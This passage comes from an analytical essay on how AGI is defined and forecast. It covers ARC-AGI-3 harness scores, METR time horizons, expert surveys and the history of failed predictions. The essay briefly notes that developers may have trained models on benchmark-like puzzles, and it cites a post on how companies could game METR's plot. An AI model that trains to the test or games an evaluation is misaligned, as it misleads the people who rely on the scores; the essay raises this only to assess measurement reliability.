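- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is one environment. The sum, Σ, runs over all the computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
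- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments would score about 0.078, or eighty times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

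Nobody can calculate this score, because there is no general way to calculate K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for ever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all, so a program that has run for a year without finishing can't always be ruled out. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) instead estimates the score by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated programs.

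The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects that justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and a difference of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter expect the differences between reasonable languages to be small. Even an exact score would only rank agents, because the formula sets no threshold for AGI.

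### Efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a program with enough built-in knowledge or practice can become good at almost any one task and still be unable to do anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody specified in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

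Chollet also rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to cover every possible environment. He thought the range of tasks people can do is the only one anyone can meaningfully assess at present, so a test of general AI should use people as its standard. He offered his definition as one researchers could use, not as the only correct one.

Each of the puzzles he designed to go with it, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only the basic knowledge that psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

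The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version, defines AGI as a system that can pick up "any skill a human can" as efficiently as people do. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on so many similar puzzles that the first two versions no longer reliably tested whether a model could adapt to something new. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

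ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. Players get a few controls and no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and how to win. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the AI took, then squares the result. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that took 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. A total of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the AI finished 60 per cent of the games.

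The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that any one person can. It tried each game on ten members of the public and required at least two of them to finish every level. The "typical" person used in the scoring is drawn only from those who completed the level, so the standard is somewhat higher than average human performance. Even so, leading models were far below it at the launch in March 2026, when the best of them scored 0.5 per cent.

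### Comparing abilities with those of adults

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grid measures what a system can already do, regardless of how it learned to do it. *Defining AI Agents* explains that the grid's designers count physical abilities as adding to generality but don't require them. They consider "competent AGI", which equals the median skilled adult at most tasks, closest to what people had usually meant by AGI.

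The grid leaves open which tasks to count. A model that reached the median on 70 out of 100 office tasks would pass. If somebody added 60 tasks that it failed, such as keeping track of a client's affairs for several months, it would reach the median on only 44 per cent of the 160. Accounts also differ on where earlier language models fall on the grid. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* puts them at "emerging AGI", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the grid's designers saw them as competent narrow AI.

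*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about what to test. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human test scores. The paper scores systems on ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and a system needs 100 per cent to count as AGI.

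| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

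The zeros for memory storage are the most informative result, because a single average would have hidden them. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for retaining what it learned from recent experience, a problem that would force a new employee to relearn the job every morning.

The total is harder to interpret. The equal weights reflect a decision to favour breadth, and different weights would give a different total. The pass mark, a full score, is also questionable, because a well-educated deaf person would lose most of the marks for auditory processing yet obviously has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task and leave people to assess them by hand with whatever good tests exist at the time, so two careful assessors could disagree.

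They also say that their score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate, which is what economic definitions, like the one in OpenAI's charter, are supposed to be about.

### Paid work as a moving standard

In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the computer scientist Julian Togelius objects that the economic standard changes whenever a machine meets it, because work that machines do better than people becomes less valuable and people find other things to do for money.

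An invented town shows how this happens. It spends £100,000 a week on four kinds of work. Then a machine arrives that outperforms people at bookkeeping and translation but can do nothing else. The price of both falls to roughly the cost of running the machine. People spend the savings on nursing, plumbing and after-school clubs, which hardly anybody could afford before.

| Work | Weekly spending before | Weekly spending after |
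|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | £40,000 | £2,000 |
| Translation | £20,000 | £1,000 |
| Nursing | £25,000 | £40,000 |
| Plumbing | £15,000 | £25,000 |
| After-school clubs | £0 | £32,000 |
| Share of spending on work the machine does better | 60% | 3% |

When the machine arrived, it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, measured by spending. It no longer does, although its abilities haven't changed. "Most" is also ambiguous. Measured by number of occupations, the machine would never have qualified, because it was never better than people at more than two of the four.

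One remedy is to fix the basket of jobs at a particular date, as statisticians do when they measure inflation. A machine that passed would then still pass if jobs later changed. But the result depends on the date chosen. Togelius points out that a thousand years ago hardly anyone would have believed how few people now work in farming. With a basket from that time, tractors and combine harvesters would get us much of the way to AGI. He adds that a language model sent back to such an economy would be of little use, because it could give advice but couldn't milk the cows.

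Togelius also thinks it preposterous that any technology could be better than people at whatever new work they invent in response to it. This argument is weaker. Past machines left people with other work partly because each machine could do only a few things. A system that could learn a new job as quickly as a person might take over the after-school clubs' accounts, then their timetables, and eventually, with a suitable body, the clubs themselves. The word "general" was meant to describe that kind of system, so the history of narrow machines can't rule it out. His objection does show that an economic definition needs a date, a list of jobs and a way of counting them.

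### Two scores for Astra on one day

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness shows the model each screen, passes on its move, and determines what information the model has about earlier turns. That information matters a great deal because a game can last hundreds of turns.

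ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model write notes and carry forward the ones it selects. Between turns, Astra therefore lost any reasoning it had left out of its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses the record when it gets long.

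The two published figures also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. The 99.9 per cent came from the "high" setting. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so its score should have been compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent. TNW admitted that its own coverage had made the same mistake.

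ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. A team at Duke University had built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a version of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but left it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence in the first result came from the people who built the harness, so *ARC-AGI-3* had excluded harness scores from the official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter is different because its features are for managing long tasks in general, and Astra did almost perfectly on games that ARC Prize keeps private. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them.

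Both scores are defensible. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember the previous turn without writing it down. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Its definition of AGI refers to a "system", and people can reasonably disagree about whether that includes the software that manages a model's memory.

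With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. But it cost much more than human players. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human players were paid about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

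ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not be proof, so it has not changed the standard after seeing the result. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of what people do has neither. A person can learn to run a school or calm a frightened patient, and 55 grid games are a small sample of "any skill a human can" acquire. The test is therefore better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. A system that fails games ordinary people can learn in ten minutes does not meet ARC Prize's definition, but a system that passes might still fail at other skills.

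### What the other definitions imply about Astra

| Definition | Requirement for AGI | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None stated | Nobody can calculate a score |
| Efficient learning (ARC Prize) | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Human level on one test with the adapter, below it with the Standard harness |
| Levels of AGI | Equals the median skilled adult at most tasks ("competent AGI") | Depends on the list of tasks |
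| Ten cognitive domains | 100% | Needs a new assessment; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Economic | Outperforms people at most valuable work | Depends on the basket of jobs, and needs evidence from real work |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025. In it, J. E. Aguilera Briones checked whether five families of definition supported the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance did. The economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems could replace workers, and the other three families did not support the claim. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so independent testers would need to agree on the verdicts to make them reliable. Astra's results have also made the verdict on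 efficient learning less clear.

People have announced verdicts on Astra anyway. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that he had given no definition, test or threshold, and the psychologist Gary Marcus made the same complaint. The consultancy Forrester, which thinks Astra qualifies, accused Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* of raising his own standard for AGI. He was one of the 33 people who signed the ten-domain definition, but he now prefers a list of ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The accusation would be stronger if Astra had passed the ten-domain test, but in August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

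### The claim that AGI was already here

Months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had argued in a February *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the answer is yes. The four authors are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

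Their argument starts from how we judge people. Nobody gives a colleague a definitive test of general intelligence. We infer it from what the colleague can do, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they apply to machines:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
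- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They concluded that leading language models had already met the first two. They thought it unreasonable to require a machine to meet the third, since few people ever do.

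In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies that success on benchmarks does not mean a system has general intelligence. Benchmarks test particular abilities under controlled conditions, whereas the original idea of AGI was about generality. He says that people who rely on benchmarks mistake increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself.

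A person's exam results are evidence of their other abilities because human abilities tend to be correlated, the pattern behind Spearman's "general intelligence" factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored research on this factor, even though that research already contains a definition of general intelligence. Language models' abilities needn't be correlated in the same way. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. An olympiad medal is therefore weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than of a teenager's.

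The distinction between intelligence and an approximation of it is less helpful unless Marcus can say what a real intelligence would do that an approximation could not. His earlier definition of AGI, quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, suggests an answer because it requires "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a person's. The tiers in the *Nature* article, as Johnson describes them, include no separate standard of reliability. If the two sides disagree about whether AGI must meet such a standard, they could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

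### Is a contested concept useless?

Togelius concludes that AGI is "a useless, even misleading concept". The lack of an agreed definition alone doesn't establish this, because many useful concepts don't have one. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some of them essentially contested, meaning that people who understand them well still disagree about how to apply them.

Some people think privacy, for example, is control over information about oneself, and others think it is freedom from intrusion. The European Union's data protection regulation still defines "personal data" and sets rules for handling it, without trying to settle what privacy is.

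Disagreement about fairness has led to discoveries. Suppose a court uses a computer program to estimate which defendants will reoffend. One standard of fairness is that a given risk score should mean the same chance of reoffending in every group. Another is that people who would not reoffend should be equally likely to get a high score in every group, and people who would reoffend should be equally likely to get a low one. Researchers proved in 2016 that when the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can fully meet both standards. They still considered fairness a useful concept, but concluded that anyone who calls a program fair should say which standard it meets.

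The same advice works for AGI, but the comparison has limits. People who disagree about privacy still agree on clear cases, such as that reading a stranger's diary violates it. With AGI, they agree only that humans are generally intelligent and that machines such as pocket calculators are not, and no machine is accepted by everyone as AGI. People also usually treat fairness as a matter of degree and try to get more of it, whereas they talk about AGI as an event that either has or hasn't happened. Disagreement over the definition is most serious for claims about whether that event has happened. Astra can be more general than GPT-4 on nearly every definition even if there is no fact about whether AGI has arrived.

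If speakers have to define AGI every time they call a particular system AGI, they can usually drop the word and just report the result. "Astra matched people's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter" is clearer than "Astra is AGI" and leaves out nothing of value. The word is still useful for naming what the definitions have in common, an interest in machines that can do or learn a wide range of things.

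One danger is that a company could claim to have reached AGI by a lenient standard, such as good exam results, and then benefit from expectations that belong to a strict one, such as the ability to do most jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who checks it, and who may revise it. Publishing the standard before the results are in also helps. ARC Prize stated at the launch of its test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, while Huang made his announcement without naming any test that Astra could have failed.

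## Have predictions of general AI been detached from the technology?

The third premise in the case against AGI is that talk about it leads to predictions with little connection to the technology. Critics can cite many failed forecasts, some by the founders of the field. But other predictions about AI have been too cautious.

### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the makers of the General Problem Solver, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". The prediction was badly wrong, whether he made it in 1965, as writers usually say, or in 1960, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

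Simon was more careful in the rest of the passage, where he distinguished what machines could do from what it would be profitable to have them do. He thought employers would use machines where their advantage over people was greatest. He expected people to keep jobs such as rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some open-ended problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face. People still held those jobs twenty years later, so his economic forecast was much better than his technological one.

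In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes, Simon also said that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he did predict that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, thirty years after that deadline.

The forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky is much less reliable as evidence. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article in *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and later called the quotation made up. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelt the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey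 could explore the Moon for months, although one historian says it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Critics can replace the disputed quotation with a similar forecast that Minsky published in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good was wrong more than once. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed the date back sixteen years and expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

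These men did not speak for the whole field. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. The last group would be right even if AGI arrived in 2023, 51 years after the survey, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish predictions.

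### A database of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked at a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50 per cent chance.

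The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which would be soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but late enough to avoid embarrassment. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 34 per cent fell in that range, as did 39 per cent of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

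Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when strong AI would arrive, but their comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had apparently read one column as showing who was an expert, when it recorded how each forecaster had justified the date. The column separated appeals to expert authority from models and arguments, so Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

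Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers, and 13 per cent among everyone else. The samples are small, but the pattern gives the critics some support, since AGI researchers were the most likely to think AGI was fairly near.

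The concept of AGI may not have caused their optimism, because people who already think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts considers this kind of selection a plausible source of bias, and also notes that optimistic predictions may be more likely to be published. Overall, it judges AI predictions to be less reliable than many other kinds but still potentially informative.

The similarity between failed and recent predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems that predictions are detached from the technology. A prediction made in 1970 for the year 2070 can't have failed yet, so the failed predictions collected in 2012 had to be fairly short-range. The forecasters aren't a representative sample of the field either. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a related collection and found that about 70 per cent came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s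 futurists, or people interviewed by one man in 2011 and 2012.

The vagueness of the concept did harm the record in one respect. Some forecasters had predicted superintelligence and others a machine slightly below human level, and Armstrong had to treat both as dates for the same event. He could not have fixed this by handling the data more carefully, because the forecasters had left unclear what they were predicting.

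### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have also made mistakes. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers could not have, but computers now translate routinely. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better with his 1965 criticisms of the AI methods of the time, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often called things impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by those methods, so readers who took him literally would have ruled out too much.

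Progress has recently been very fast on tests whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, at about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch had by then found errors in 42 per cent of problems across all the FrontierMath tiers, and Astra was scored on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. This explains little of the rise, because even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent would correspond to only about 9 per cent on the rest. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose almost as sharply in six months.

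The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. It said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

Even specialists who follow AI closely have been too cautious in their predictions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to the company's use of AI in its own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards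 Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which only just reaches the bottom of METR's range.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate the improvement.

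### METR's time horizon

METR is better known for a chart of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person takes to do the task, and the model is usually several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

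1. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
2. It has the model try each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A simple version of the curve is p = 1/(1 + t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon. METR also estimates how steeply the real curve falls. If h is four hours, this simple version gives the model an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 50 per cent for a four-hour task and 20 per cent for a sixteen-hour task. The same model's horizon could therefore be four hours or one hour, depending on whether people require a 50 or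 80 per cent success rate.

The 2025 paper reported that the 50 per cent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

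The models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length. Suppose a model solves seven of a test's ten longest tasks, each of which takes people 16 hours. The simple curve then puts its horizon at about 37 hours. If the model had solved eight, the estimate would be 64 hours, and if it had solved six, 24 hours. METR had already enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, but METR (2026) reported that only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer.

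The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them might cut the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 per cent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which mattered most in 2025, and that companies could train for them because METR had published the topics. One reply was that several years of earlier results and similar trends in other data also support exponential growth. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does not show that small differences between models are reliable.

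In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

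This allows a rough check on the forecast implied by the 2025 paper. Astra was released 17 months after o3. If o3's 110 minutes had kept doubling every seven months, the best model would have reached about 10 hours by then. Doubling every four months would have given about 35 hours, much closer to a working week. The long-run trend was therefore too slow, and the suggestion that growth had recently sped up was right. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast is still far easier to check than Minsky's "substantially solved".

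### What the tests leave out

A time horizon of a week does not mean that a model can do an employee's work for a week. METR's human testers have little background on each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. The original tasks also had clear instructions and results that a computer could score. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

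The horizon also varies with the kind of task. METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can check the answers. That is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as with choosing a research direction, where it may take years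 to learn whether the choice was right.

Records of real work give shorter time horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

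A horizon of a few hours at most is less than a tenth of a 40-hour week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a larger gap at 80 per cent reliability. By his calculations, models reach that level on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap depends on whose working time is measured, since a specialist may do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times. That difference is too small to explain the whole gap, but Naam's OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

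Both kinds of evidence show improvement. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the improvement is not confined to tests. Forecasters go wrong when they apply a time horizon measured on tidy software tasks to all work.

### How far present forecasts diverge

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) gives the dates predicted by FRI's panel. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, combines the answers of about 1,800 or 1,900 people on each of two questions.

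| Forecasters | Event | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (2060 a year earlier) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 (2164 a year earlier) |
| FRI experts, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
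| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |

Differing definitions explain part of the spread. The later Metaculus date, for instance, is for a harder event that requires physical skills such as assembling a model car. The FRI dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the middle dates would be later without that assumption. The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. All these forecasts came before Astra.

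A deeper problem is that the surveyed researchers gave inconsistent forecasts. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the forecasts for these two events were 69 years apart. Neither question used the term AGI, and both defined the event in terms of cost and quality. The respondents apparently had no stable view of when it would happen, and gave very different answers when the wording led them to think about jobs instead of tasks. The forecast for tasks also changed by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

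*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, is at the fast end of the predictions. The project graded the scenario early in 2026 and found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Naam argues that the scenario now overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold, but Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic show that research acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario. These assessments are compatible, because a company's research can speed up even if its agents fail at many long tasks and people have to finish the work.

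Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. LeCun told Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His forecast is about the method, so it could be right even if another kind of system reached human level next year. To make it testable, he would have to say what language models will remain unable to do, and whether a model still counts as a language model after developers add images, tools and long-term memory.

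### Is the concept of AGI to blame?

Many forecasts about narrow AI were not noticeably better than those about general AI, which suggests that the concept of general AI did not cause the errors. Simon's chess forecast was about a machine that only had to play one game, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon outperform a single profession, radiologists. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable expert systems, not human-level AI. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and promoters imagined a diagnostic program better than any doctor. In 1984, researchers introduced the term "AI winter" for the disappointment they feared would follow.

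Armstrong and Sotala offer a more general explanation. Experts usually judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Experts forecasting a new technology have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish problems that yield to more work and money from problems that need a new idea. Engineers can often estimate how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will arrive. Someone who predicts a date for AGI by extrapolating the speed of computers assumes that no new ideas are needed, often without arguing for it.

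AGI makes these difficulties worse, because forecasters can leave the event undefined and, as Good did, move the date when it fails to arrive. Companies that need investment also have a reason to predict it early. But forecasters can correct these faults without giving up the concept. METR's researchers defined a quantity, published their method, and reported when the models had become too capable for it to measure well. The result was informative about progress on software tasks, though it couldn't give a date for AGI. Premise 3 is right about many forecasts, but wrong if it means that all forecasting of more general AI is detached from the technology.

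Critics who see AI only as a set of tools would have avoided Simon's mistaken prediction about all human work, but they would also have had little reason to expect general-purpose models. Lighthill, for example, thought general-purpose programs were hopeless. Anyone who extrapolated from the successful AI products of 2015 would have predicted better translation and image recognition from separate systems, not one model that could translate, write letters and correct code.

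Believers in AGI expected a general system, but most of them looked for it in designs for whole minds or in a mathematical theory of learning. Hardly anyone in either camp seems to have predicted that training a program to guess the next word would produce one. Claude Shannon, who had helped McCarthy organise the Dartmouth workshop, came closer than most. He suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component did a job that was easy to describe. This describes a modern neural network well. He gave no date, and thought designing such a machine might require "very penetrating insights".

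## Does the pursuit of AGI divert research, money and attention?

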